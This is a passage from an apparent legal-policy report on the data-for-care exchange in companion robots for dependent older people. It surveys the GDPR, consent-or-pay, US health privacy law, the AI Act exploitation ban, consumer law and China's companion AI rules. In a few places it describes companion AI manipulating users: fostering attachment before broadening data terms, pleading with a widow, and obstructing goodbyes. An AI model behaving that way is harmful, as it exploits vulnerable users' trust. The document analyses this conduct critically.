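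The last column depends on whether the person consents freely. Article 7(4) of the GDPR requires regulators and courts to take "utmost account" of whether a service is conditional on consent to processing that the service doesn't need. Recital 43, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, presumes that such consent is not free. Lawyers disagree about whether this bans such conditions, because the article leaves room for exceptions and a recital is not binding by itself.

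In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB rejected the defence that anyone who dislikes a company's terms can buy from a competitor, partly because a person's freedom would then depend on what competitors happen to offer. This defence would be especially weak if the robot company used it against a woman who has no other help. Under Recital 43, consent is also doubtful when there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, particularly if one of them is a public authority. A public agency that handed out the robots and wanted the data for itself would therefore find it even harder to rely on her consent.

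Valid consent still wouldn't permit every use. Article 5 requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and to use no more than those purposes need. "Improving our services" is probably too vague to cover model training, since the EDPB's predecessor gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that isn't specific enough. A company that wants its robot to understand slurred speech may need recordings of slurred speech, but it doesn't need the speakers' family histories. If a company collected conversations only to provide companionship, it can't simply decide later to train a model on them.

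The company could still train models if it changed its terms. It could provide every care feature whether or not the user agrees to the training, and ask for that agreement separately, with the setting off by default. A user who agreed could withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. Be My Eyes comes close to this with its opt-out for video sharing, but under the GDPR, failing to opt out doesn't count as consent.

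Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful, so a user's words may continue to influence a model after she changes her mind. If the company had no right to train on them, a regulator can even order it to delete the model, according to an EDPB opinion on AI models from December 2024. The GDPR has no rule on who may consent for an adult who can't, and leaves that to national law.

### Paying to keep data private

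A company might hope to solve the problem by selling a more private version. Meta tried this in November 2023, when it asked European users of Facebook and Instagram to choose between paying a monthly fee and accepting personalised advertising. Regulators in the Netherlands, Norway and Hamburg soon asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether people who choose the free version of such a service really consent. In its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), the EDPB concluded that large online platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if those are the only two options. It based this conclusion on detriment, imbalance of power, conditionality and granularity.

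Detriment means that a person loses too much by refusing, either because the fee is so high that she has no real choice or because she loses a service that is important for taking part in social life. Suppose the companion company offers the narrow data terms for $80 a month, exactly what it loses by giving up the broad data. The woman with no other help would gain $280 a month from this version and only $150 from the broad terms, so she would pay if she could. If she can't, she must still choose between the broad terms and no companion.

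The EDPB judges whether there is an imbalance of power by considering a company's position in the market, how hard it is to leave, how far people rely on the service and who mainly uses it. A start-up has little market power, and a companion robot doesn't become more useful when a user's friends have one too. But a robot's users may rely on it every day, and many of them are old, ill or lonely. Someone who has told a robot her stories for two years will also find it hard to start again with another.

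On conditionality, the EDPB follows the Facebook case, in which the court said that users who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The EDPB adds that a company that charges should consider also offering a free version that uses less data. In the example, the company earns $40 a month from the narrow terms without charging users, so it would struggle to show that a fee is necessary. If high running costs made the narrow terms lose money, a fee that covered the loss would be easier to defend. A company that already gets a subscription from a public agency has less reason to charge the user.

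Granularity means that people can accept one purpose and refuse another. A single consent button for model training, market research and sharing data with partners would fail this test even if refusing were free.

The opinion covers only large online platforms and behavioural advertising, so its conclusion about "most cases" doesn't automatically apply to a small care company that trains models. Its criteria still apply, because they come from the GDPR's consent rules, which bind companies of every size. Detriment may be a bigger problem in care, since a person can live without Facebook more easily than without the only thing that reminds her to take her medicine. But a small company with real competitors and high costs has a better case for charging a fee than Meta does.

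Alliance Digitale's *Position paper on the EDPBs ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay Models* (2024) criticizes the opinion on behalf of the digital advertising industry. It says the EDPB adopted the opinion hastily and without consulting the companies affected. It also reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner publicly distanced himself from the opinion, although Hamburg had helped to request it. The industry has an obvious interest here, but if regulators disagree, a care company may get different answers in different countries.

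The EDPB promised guidelines with a wider scope, PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* reports. Contentpass (2025), which runs consent-or-pay systems for publishers, was still calling for them in October 2025. *Consent*, the EDPB's list of its documents on the subject, lists nothing between the 2024 opinion and the April 2026 draft guidelines on scientific research, and there is no sign that the wider guidelines have been published.

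Guidance is clearer for the largest platforms. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, draft guidelines from the EDPB and the European Commission would require "gatekeepers", the companies covered by the EU's Digital Markets Act, to get separate consent before combining data from different services, including for AI training. The guidelines would not cover a robot start-up, which is far too small to be a gatekeeper.

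### When data count as payment

The EDPB insists in its opinion that personal data are not a tradeable commodity. EU contract law nevertheless recognises that people provide them in exchange for services. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives consumers rights when a digital service is faulty, including consumers who provide personal data instead of money. Those consumers are not covered if the company uses their data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements. The directive therefore makes nearly the same distinction as that between care use and secondary use, and treats secondary use as what the consumer gives in return for the service.

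The Commission's original proposal called such data "counter-performance". The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, objected in 2017 that a market in personal data may exist, as one in human organs does, but that this doesn't mean the law should endorse it. Legislators kept the protection but dropped the term and added a recital saying that personal data can't be considered a commodity.

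Someone who gives a company personal data instead of money can require it to fix a faulty service. She can also end the contract over a minor fault, which a customer who pays money can't do. However, she can't get a price reduction, because she paid no money. The directive doesn't limit how much data a company may take in return for a service that works, and it excludes healthcare provided by health professionals. It would protect the user of a free companion app more clearly than the user of a free robot, because a robot that comes with its software generally falls under a separate directive on goods, which covers only sales for money.

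The directive lets national law determine what happens to the contract when a person withdraws consent. Under Germany's civil code, the contract remains valid and the company can't claim compensation for the lost data. But the company may end a continuing contract at once if it can't reasonably be expected to wait out the normal notice period. This rule is sensible for a music app, but it could mean that a dependent person loses her companion because she used her right to withdraw.

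### The Digital Omnibus and care data

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. As of December 2026, its changes to the GDPR are still proposals. The member states agreed on a common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the European Parliament has received more than 1,000 amendments but has not adopted a position, which it must do before negotiations can start. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that position in February.

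The member states' text would add an article on AI to the GDPR. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a company could process personal data to develop or run AI systems on the basis of its legitimate interest, without consent. It would still have to weigh that interest against people's own interests, and people could object. But the privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the added safeguards only repeat existing duties. If noyb is right, the doubts about legitimate interest in the Irish example would disappear.

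The company would still have to comply with Article 9. The text's exception for health data covers only data that end up in training material incidentally, and a company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception might help the provider of a general chatbot whose users sometimes mention an illness. A companion that asks how someone slept and whether she took her tablets collects health data on purpose, so its provider would still need explicit consent. Some providers might respond by describing their robots as entertainment, and regulators would then have to decide whether the robots collect lonely users' complaints about their health only incidentally.

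The Omnibus could also affect what providers pass on to other companies. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. But according to KIberblick, their text would treat coded records as non-personal when the recipient can't identify the people behind them. An AI company could then train on a provider's conversations without following the GDPR if nothing in them identified the speakers, which is hard to ensure when people talk about their own lives. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comment in September, may clarify how much a company has to remove.

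The Omnibus also has a separate part on AI, in force since July according to KIberblick. One of its changes makes it easier to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI. This might help disabled people, for example if developers test whether a speech recogniser fails people with speech disorders. IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* reports that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members of Parliament leading on the Omnibus, objected that this change assumes AI systems need fewer safeguards than other ways of processing the same data. Parliament's text on the GDPR changes still under discussion may well be stricter than the member states'. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June draft that largely preserves safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions.

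A provider might also call its model training scientific research. The GDPR treats research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, if there are suitable safeguards, and national law can allow research on health data without consent. The preamble counts technological development and privately funded work as research, but the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent limit the term to projects that follow the methodological and ethical standards of their field. A study of whether a robot relieves loneliness could qualify, but routine retraining of a commercial model probably would not.

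The EDPB's draft Guidelines 1/2026, from April, should help settle what counts as research. They went out for public consultation, and no final version seems to have followed. The Omnibus could change the GDPR itself, which even final guidelines could only interpret. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus includes a definition of scientific research that expressly allows for a commercial interest. If the final law keeps such a definition, providers will have a stronger incentive to describe product development as research.

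### Health privacy in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so a dependent person's rights vary with who supplies the service, who pays for it and where she lives.

| Law | Who must comply | Secondary use of health data | Can a company make agreement a condition of the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA privacy rule | Health plans, most healthcare providers, and contractors handling patient data for them | Often needs a signed authorisation, with exceptions for healthcare operations and de-identified data | Generally not |
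| Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) | Companies of any size that serve people in the state | Needs specific consent; a sale needs a signed authorisation that expires after a year | Not for a sale; less clear for other uses |
| Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act (2024) | Mainly companies with data on at least 35,000 people in the state | Banned unless strictly necessary for the product or service requested; sale banned | No, because consent makes no difference |

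Under HIPAA, a hospital can't refuse to treat a patient because she won't sign an authorisation to sell her records. The hospital can require an authorisation for treatment that is part of a research study, and there are a few other exceptions. But HIPAA allows hospitals and health plans to use patient data without authorisation for their own "healthcare operations", including quality improvement. It also stops protecting data once someone has de-identified them, for example by removing 18 kinds of identifier. A hospital can then let an AI company train on the records, so it seldom needs to make treatment conditional on a patient's authorisation.

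A company that sells a companion directly to consumers usually falls outside HIPAA, and ElliQ's privacy policy states that its service is not subject to the law. But if a health plan hires a robot's maker to handle patients' information on its behalf, the maker becomes a "business associate" and can't freely use that information for its own purposes. Two people with the same robot may therefore have different rights because one of them got it through a health plan.

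Washington passed its act partly to regulate companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. The act applies to inferences as well as recorded facts, so a guess about someone's memory based on how she talks is health data. A company needs consent for anything not necessary to provide the service the person requested, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. A company can't refuse goods or services to people who won't sign an authorization for the sale of their data. The act has no equally explicit rule for model training, but it defines consent as "freely given" and forbids unlawful discrimination against people who use their rights.

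Jan Worrell, who lives in Washington and got her ElliQ through a nonprofit, has these protections. They are less certain for people who get the robot through the state's Medicaid programme, because the act exempts contractors while they process data on behalf of a government agency. A contractor that trained models for its own benefit would presumably not be acting on the agency's behalf. Still, it would be odd if people who qualify for public long-term care had to argue about an exemption that doesn't affect Worrell, who is independent enough to drive herself to yoga.

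Maryland's law avoids the difficulties of consent by removing the choice. Dena Divelbiss, the ElliQ user in Maryland with early-onset Alzheimer's disease, could not let a company covered by the act train a model on what she says about her pain unless the training was strictly necessary for the service she had asked for. This protects people who would agree only because they have no other help, but it also stops people who would gladly share their data to improve the robot. Companies may dispute what is strictly necessary, particularly since the act lets them use data internally to repair technical errors, and they could argue that a robot that misunderstands its user has such an error.

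The size threshold leaves a larger gap. A company with data on fewer than 35,000 Maryland residents is exempt from these limits unless it has data on at least 10,000 and earns more than a fifth of its revenue from selling personal data. New York's Office for the Aging had given out only about 800 ElliQ robots when it announced the results of its pilot. A company that makes companion robots could therefore hold far more intimate data about its users than a supermarket chain holds about its customers, and still be too small for the Maryland act to cover.

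### What regulators have punished

The best European precedent on making a service conditional on consent is a 2021 case against Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people. Norway's data protection authority fined the company 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million) for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. Users had to accept the whole privacy policy to use the app, and just being on it suggested something about their sexual orientation, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects in the same way as health. A companion robot with all-or-nothing terms would raise both problems, and its users would usually find it harder to leave.

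In 2025, Italy's data protection regulator fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly because the company had not identified a legal basis for its processing of personal data. The regulator opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its AI model. Replika's users confide in it much as ElliQ's users confide in ElliQ, although Replika is not a care service.

The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. Britain's Information Commissioner found in 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law, because patients would not have expected it to use their records this way. The app was meant to help patients, and doctors later valued it, but the case shows that testing a product doesn't count as care just because the product has a good medical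 purpose.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has mostly relied on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, promised to keep users' mental health information private but passed some of it to Facebook and other companies for advertising. In 2023 it agreed to pay $7.8 million. GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, agreed to pay $1.5 million the same year after sharing information about users' medicines and conditions with advertising companies.

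In 2023, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had let employees view customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without proper consent, relying on dense terms that few people would read. Ring paid $5.8 million and had to delete some of the videos, along with the models it had built from them. Having to delete a model may deter a company more than a payment of that size.

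The FTC acted against BetterHelp, GoodRx and Ring largely because they hid what they were doing or broke their promises. The FTC would find it much harder to accuse a provider of deception if that provider described its broad data request in plain words, obtained a clear signature and kept to the terms, even if everyone who signed had no other source of care.

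## Laws against taking advantage of vulnerable people

Several laws forbid taking advantage of vulnerable people, whatever those people have signed. But legislators wrote most of them with swindlers and pushy salesmen in mind, so those laws apply to cases of serious harm, pressure or lost money. A care-for-data exchange that leaves a dependent person better off may involve none of these.

### The EU's ban on exploitative AI

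Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
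3. The exploitation has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link from the exploitation through the behaviour to the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

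In its guidelines, the Commission says that some older people have reduced cognitive capacity or struggle with complicated technology, which leaves them open to scams and coercive tactics. One of its examples is a robot meant to assist older people that instead forces them to do certain activities, causing serious psychological harm. Another is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits disabled people's limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. The Commission adds that the ban does not affect assistive robots, personal assistants and health applications in general. None of the guidelines' examples about older or disabled people involves someone giving up personal data.

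### Does the ban cover a beneficial exchange?

Suppose a provider sells the companion service in Ireland and makes only the broad data request. The woman with no other help accepts it and is $150 a month better off.

The provider has put an AI system on the market, but it is less clear that the system exploits a vulnerability the Act covers. According to the Commission, loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. The woman needs help because of her age or disability, but the provider's advantage comes from her having no alternative, which may result from a budget cut. Her situation would count if she lived in extreme poverty. The Act also requires the AI system to do the exploiting, and in this case the exploitation happens mostly through a standard contract. The ban would fit better if the robot asked for such a wide range of data during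 a friendly chat, or picked out isolated users to ask.

Material distortion means a substantial effect that leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done. The woman compares her options and accepts the broad request because it is the best one. The lack of home visits leads her to accept it, not the software.

Significant harm is harder still to show. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and loss of privacy does not clearly fit any of these. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover a companion whose human-like manner makes people use it more, as long as it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Benefits can also outweigh harm. In one example, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the health benefit outweighs temporary discomfort. A provider could similarly argue that reminders and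 company outweigh lost privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for the ban is high and partly subjective.

The best opposing argument is that lost privacy can be permanent. The Commission says that long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant, that older and disabled people may suffer significantly from something others could bear, and that uncertainty calls for precaution. A woman cannot take back conversations that a company has already shared. The smoking example doesn't help the provider much, because quitting is unavoidably uncomfortable, but the provider could offer the same care without the broad data.

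This argument is strongest when the companion itself changes what a person will accept, as when the woman with home visits grew attached to the service and then accepted its broad terms. Article 5(1)(b) does not require that the provider intended this or, unlike the neighbouring ban on manipulative AI, that the system impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

| Condition | Broad request from the start | Companion builds attachment, then broadens its terms |
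|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market | Met | Met |
| Exploits a listed vulnerability | Doubtful | Met if it makes use of cognitive decline, for example, but not if it relies on loneliness alone |
| Material distortion | Probably not | Quite possibly |
| Significant harm | Probably not | Only with evidence of serious harm, such as unhealthy dependency or likely fraud |

Even in the second case, a regulator would need to show more than a loss of privacy to be confident of winning. The ban on manipulative AI in Article 5(1)(a) can cover exploiting loneliness, but it also requires significant harm.

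### Vulnerable consumers

EU consumer law has no such requirement. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that are likely to distort consumers' economic decisions, even if the loss is small. Normally, regulators ask how an average consumer would react. But if a company could foresee that a practice would affect only a group that is vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", regulators ask how an average member of that group would react. A data clause that a typical shopper would notice might still mislead a typical user of a companion robot.

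The directive also bans aggressive practices, including using a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A provider might break this rule if its robot pleaded with a recently widowed woman to accept new data terms. It probably would not if it explained the broad request calmly and let her take it or leave it, since her decision would be well informed.

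In 2018, Italy's competition authority fined Facebook for telling people that its service was free without properly explaining the commercial use of their data, and for pressuring them into sharing data with other companies. The courts upheld the first finding and struck down the second. A company that advertises a "free" robot while making money from its users' data therefore takes a legal risk, but it can largely avoid it by being open about the exchange.

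The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 offers a remedy that would suit dependent people better. If a standard term creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment, contrary to good faith, it does not bind her, but the rest of the contract continues if it can work without that term. A dependent person could therefore keep her care robot and lose only the data clause. However, courts cannot use the directive to review the fairness of a price stated in plain language, and a provider might argue that the broad data it collects are the price. She could answer that EU legislators have refused to treat personal data as a commodity, but the more openly the provider describes data as payment, the stronger its argument.

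The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and as of December it is still a proposal. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the act would apply 12 months after entering into force. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation and let the Commission fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

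The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. The new test refers to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough "to impair the consumer's judgment". That could include a recent bereavement. The test would be less useful to a woman whose home visits have ended, because her judgement may be sound even though she has no better offer.

Two other provisions could matter for care data. One would stop companies from using sensitive data, such as health data, to profile people for targeted advertising. The other would ban harmful personalised pricing when a company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a consumer is vulnerable. A provider that made the broad request only to isolated users would be doing something similar, but it is unclear whether a demand for data would count as a price. Companies would not have to collect extra data to find out who is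 vulnerable, though a companion robot's maker often knows already.

In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed Digital Fairness Act omits it, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but say its protection against AI agents and personalised prices needs closer study.

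In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against an unfair practice even when the company has deceived nobody. To count as unfair, the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A woman with no other help can't easily avoid the broad request, but the provider would say that her $150 gain outweighs any injury. The FTC could reply that the data use brings her no benefit, because she would get the same care without it.

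### Undue influence, unconscionability and rescue at sea

In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), an elderly English farmer had mortgaged his home, his only real asset, to support his son's failing business. The Court of Appeal released him from the deal. Lord Denning, one of the judges, argued that several separate rules, including those on undue influence, unconscionable bargains and rescues at sea, protect people whose bargaining power is badly impaired. The House of Lords rejected this general principle in 1985, so English courts still apply each rule separately.

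Undue influence concerns how one side gets the other's consent. English courts presume it when a person trusts someone and makes a deal with them that calls for an explanation. The other side then has to show that the person decided freely, for example because they had independent advice. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient, the law assumes that one person has influence over the other, but someone with a companion robot would have to prove that influence. She might succeed if she confided in the robot every day and it encouraged her to accept the broad terms. She would probably fail if she read the terms by herself and accepted them because she had no other help, since her decision would then result from need rather than influence. She could also lose the robot if she won, because the usual remedy is to set aside the whole deal.

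Unconscionability also depends on the contract's terms. In *Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), an American court described it as a lack of meaningful choice combined with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. The woman has no meaningful choice, but the provider could point out that she gets more than half of the surplus.

Canada's Supreme Court answered a similar argument in *Uber Technologies v Heller* (2020). It said that almost any deal improves things for someone in desperate circumstances, so courts should look at whether the stronger side has been unduly enriched, for example by charging far more than the usual price. This approach, which resembles Wertheimer's test, would let the woman challenge the broad request even though she is better off accepting it, especially if people with home visits get the same service on narrow terms.

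However, unconscionability is mainly a defence against someone trying to enforce a contract. A lender needs a court's help to collect an unpaid debt, but a provider collects the data every day without suing anyone. The woman would have to go to court herself, get the data clause struck out and then argue that the provider had used her data without permission.

Salvage law, which covers the rescue of ships and cargo, comes closest to the case of the hiker in the desert. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), one ship was drifting towards another in bad weather, and the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The captain agreed, but the court later set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200 instead. The International Convention on Salvage (1989) allows courts to annul or change a contract if someone agreed to inequitable terms under the influence of danger, or if the payment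 is far too high or too low for the service. Courts are supposed to set rewards large enough to encourage future rescues.

A court that applied this approach to the companion service would replace the broad request with the narrow one, and add a fee if the provider needed it to cover the cost of developing the robot. The court could avoid both enforcing an extortionate deal and leaving the rescuer with nothing.

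Salvage law doesn't apply on land, so it can serve only as a guide here, and care differs from a rescue in two ways. A court hears a salvage case after the rescue, when the tug can no longer withdraw its help, but a care provider that loses in court could end the service the next month. A court can also cut a payment from £1,000 to £200, but it can't easily undo the use of conversations that have already trained an AI model.

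The convention treats people differently from property. Ships' masters must help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, if they can do so without serious danger to their own ship, and the people they save owe no payment under the convention. A public agency with a duty to provide care is more like these masters than like the tug.

### Elder-exploitation statutes

Many places have laws against exploiting older or disabled people, but these laws usually refer to money and property. Under England's Care Act 2014, for example, financial abuse includes having "money or other property" stolen or misused, or being pressured over it. California's law covers people aged 65 or over and younger adults whose physical or mental limitations make it hard for them to carry out normal activities or protect their rights. It forbids taking their property for a wrongful use or by undue influence.

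Washington State, where Jan Worrell lives, defines financial exploitation as the illegal or improper use of a vulnerable adult's "property, income, resources, or trust funds" for someone else's profit. Many people who can get ElliQ through the state's Medicaid programme would count as vulnerable adults because they receive care at home. A court would probably read "resources" as financial, like the other items on the list, though a lawyer could argue that these people's conversations are a resource from which the company profits.

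Personal data also fit poorly into property law, because a company that copies a woman's conversations doesn't deprive her of her memories the way a thief deprives her of her savings. American courts have still sometimes let people sue over the profits from their data. In a 2020 case about Facebook's tracking of users, a federal appeals court held that California law can require a company to give up profits it made unjustly from people's data, even if those people lost no money. The ruling helps show that data have value, but it doesn't make them property under an elder-exploitation statute.

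Another Washington definition may fit better. The state counts "personal exploitation" as a form of abuse, which includes using undue influence to make a vulnerable adult perform services for someone else's benefit. Legislators presumably had unpaid chores in mind, but hours of conversation that a company uses to train a model could arguably count as a service. The argument would still require undue influence and probably some injury, so it would not cover a woman who understood the broad request, accepted it and gained from it.

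These statutes are more useful when data lead to a loss of money. California's law also applies to anyone who assists in taking the money, so it might cover a data broker that knowingly supplied a fraudster with a list of trusting older people. A provider that only sold data to the broker would be harder to hold liable unless it should have known the data would be used for fraud.

### China's rules on companion AI

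China regulates companion services more directly, through rules on human-like AI that took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules cover services that imitate a human personality and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. A robot like ElliQ would probably fall under them, but a simple fall sensor would not.

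The article on older users is mild. Providers must guide them towards healthy use, display safety warnings prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and protect their legal rights. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a draft published in December 2025 that would also have stopped services from simulating older users' relatives. The final rules ban virtual relatives only for minors. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the final rules also encourage companies to develop companionship services for older people.

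The rules have no article specifically for disabled adults who are not elderly. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose also considering people's mental condition.

The rule on training is stricter. Unless another law allows it, a provider needs users' separate consent, beyond their acceptance of the general terms, to train models on sensitive personal information from their conversations. Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes an earlier draft that required people to opt in before a company could train on any of their interaction data. The final version covers only sensitive information, which under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 includes health data and a person's movements. A story about a grandson's wedding might not qualify.

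That 2021 law also has a general rule against making a service conditional on consent to data processing. Together, the two sets of rules would make it hard for a provider in China to require the broad data in exchange for companionship, even from a user who would gain from the deal.

Other provisions bar a companion from coaxing personal information out of users or emotionally manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user asks to leave, the companion must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This rule would prohibit many of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

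The fines in the new rules are small. The normal maximum is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if a violation harms someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins. In the companion service example, the broad request earns the provider an extra $80 a month from each user who has no other help, so 188 such users would cover the normal maximum in a month. Authorities can also order a company to stop the service, and violations of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring much larger fines.

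### Companion chatbot laws in US states

American states have been passing laws on companion chatbots too, but mainly to protect children. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when a chatbot interacts with someone under 18. These protections do not cover older adults with dementia. The law takes effect on 1 January, and the state's attorney general can sue companies that break it (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

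California's new law could help some older people by accident. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. A general chatbot company that didn't want to check ages would therefore have to protect dependent adults too. But the maker of a robot for older people could easily establish that its users are adults, and would then not have to give them the extra protections.

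Both states already had more limited laws that also cover adults. These require companies to make clear that a companion is not human and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared these laws with China's draft and concluded that the American approach lets people decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervenes mainly to prevent extremes such as suicide and self-harm. The terms on which a lonely adult hands over her conversations do not fall into that category.

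Utah has gone further on data, but only for chatbots that offer something like therapy. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots bars suppliers, with some exceptions, from selling or sharing what users tell the chatbots. The law protects adults as well as children, but it doesn't expressly stop a supplier from training its own models on the conversations.

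## Ways of governing the exchange

Outside the EU and China, a provider can often make the broad data request lawfully, as long as it is open about it. Lawmakers and public agencies have at least five ways to change this. They could forbid conditionality, ban particular secondary uses, require providers to be loyal to their users, give users a share of the gains, or improve what people have if they refuse. The same questions apply to each:

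- Does it make people less dependent on one provider?
- Does it limit requests for data that care doesn't need?
- Do useful services stay available?
- Can the person still make her own choices?
- Does it work when she can no longer decide for herself?

In the companion service example, the woman with no other help gains $150 a month from the broad request and the provider gains $120. With the narrow request, she gains $360 and the provider gains $40.

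### Forbidding conditionality

Under a rule against conditionality, a provider may ask to use people's data for secondary purposes but must give the same service to those who say no. A data protection authority would usually enforce the rule, as in the EU.

Apple has run the largest trial of the idea. Since April 2021, it has required iPhone apps to ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps and websites, and an app may not shut out people who refuse. By most estimates, a majority refused, so many people who had put up with tracking evidently didn't want it. Meta told investors in early 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year, yet Facebook stayed free. But Apple also competes with the companies it was restricting, and in 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million over how it had applied the system, which the authority thought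 was particularly hard on small publishers.

Both requests in the example involve secondary use, so a strict rule would let the woman refuse both and keep a service worth $400 a month to her. The provider would then lose $30 a month on her. To break even without charging anyone, it would need about 43 per cent of its users to volunteer the narrow data, which are worth $70 a month per user. Alternatively, a payer could cover the loss through a subscription. At $700 a year, roughly ElliQ's price, this would bring in $58 a month and leave the provider $28 after the running cost.

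A looser rule might let the provider require usage statistics but not conversations. The provider would then have to make the narrow request, and it would keep its $40. But someone would have to decide which kinds of data are modest enough to require, and companies would argue for as many as possible.

A provider could also get around the rule by charging people who refuse. California generally forbids companies from penalising people for using their privacy rights, but allows a price difference reasonably related to the value of their data. In the example, that could justify charging $150 a month to keep everything private, which few people on Medicaid could pay. A robot could also keep asking until its owner gave in.

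Regulators would struggle to check what happens after someone refuses to share data. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed 50 products for older adults and their carers, few gave clear information about how sensitive data are used in machine learning. An inspector can see that an app has no opt-out, but needs access to the company's systems to find out whether an opt-out works.

The rule protects a right to refuse, which someone with advanced dementia may be unable to use. For her, it matters more that secondary uses of her data are off by default, and that nobody can turn them on for her without a good reason.

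### Banning some uses outright

A ban on selling care data or using them for advertising or insurance pricing would apply regardless of what anyone had signed. This suits people with impaired capacity because the protection doesn't depend on their understanding what they agreed to. Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data is too new to show much about how such bans work, but the United States has longer experience with restricting the use of genetic information.

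The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers to use genetic information to set premiums or decide whom to cover, and customers can't sign this protection away. The act does not apply to long-term care insurance, so a woman who learns that she carries a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease has no federal protection when she tries to buy it. Florida closed this gap for its residents in 2020. But a robot might detect a change in someone's speech, from which an insurer could infer a similar risk without using genetic information. A ban on using such data to price insurance, whether or not the data is genetic, would cover both cases.

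A serious objection from insurers is that if customers know their own risk and the insurer doesn't, people likely to need care will buy more cover and premiums will rise for everyone. *Genetic Testing for Alzheimer's Disease and Its Impact on Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick et al., 2005) found that people who learned they carried the Alzheimer's risk variant were almost six times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as people who weren't told their result. The problem is probably smaller with companion robots, because many users don't know what the software has inferred about them.

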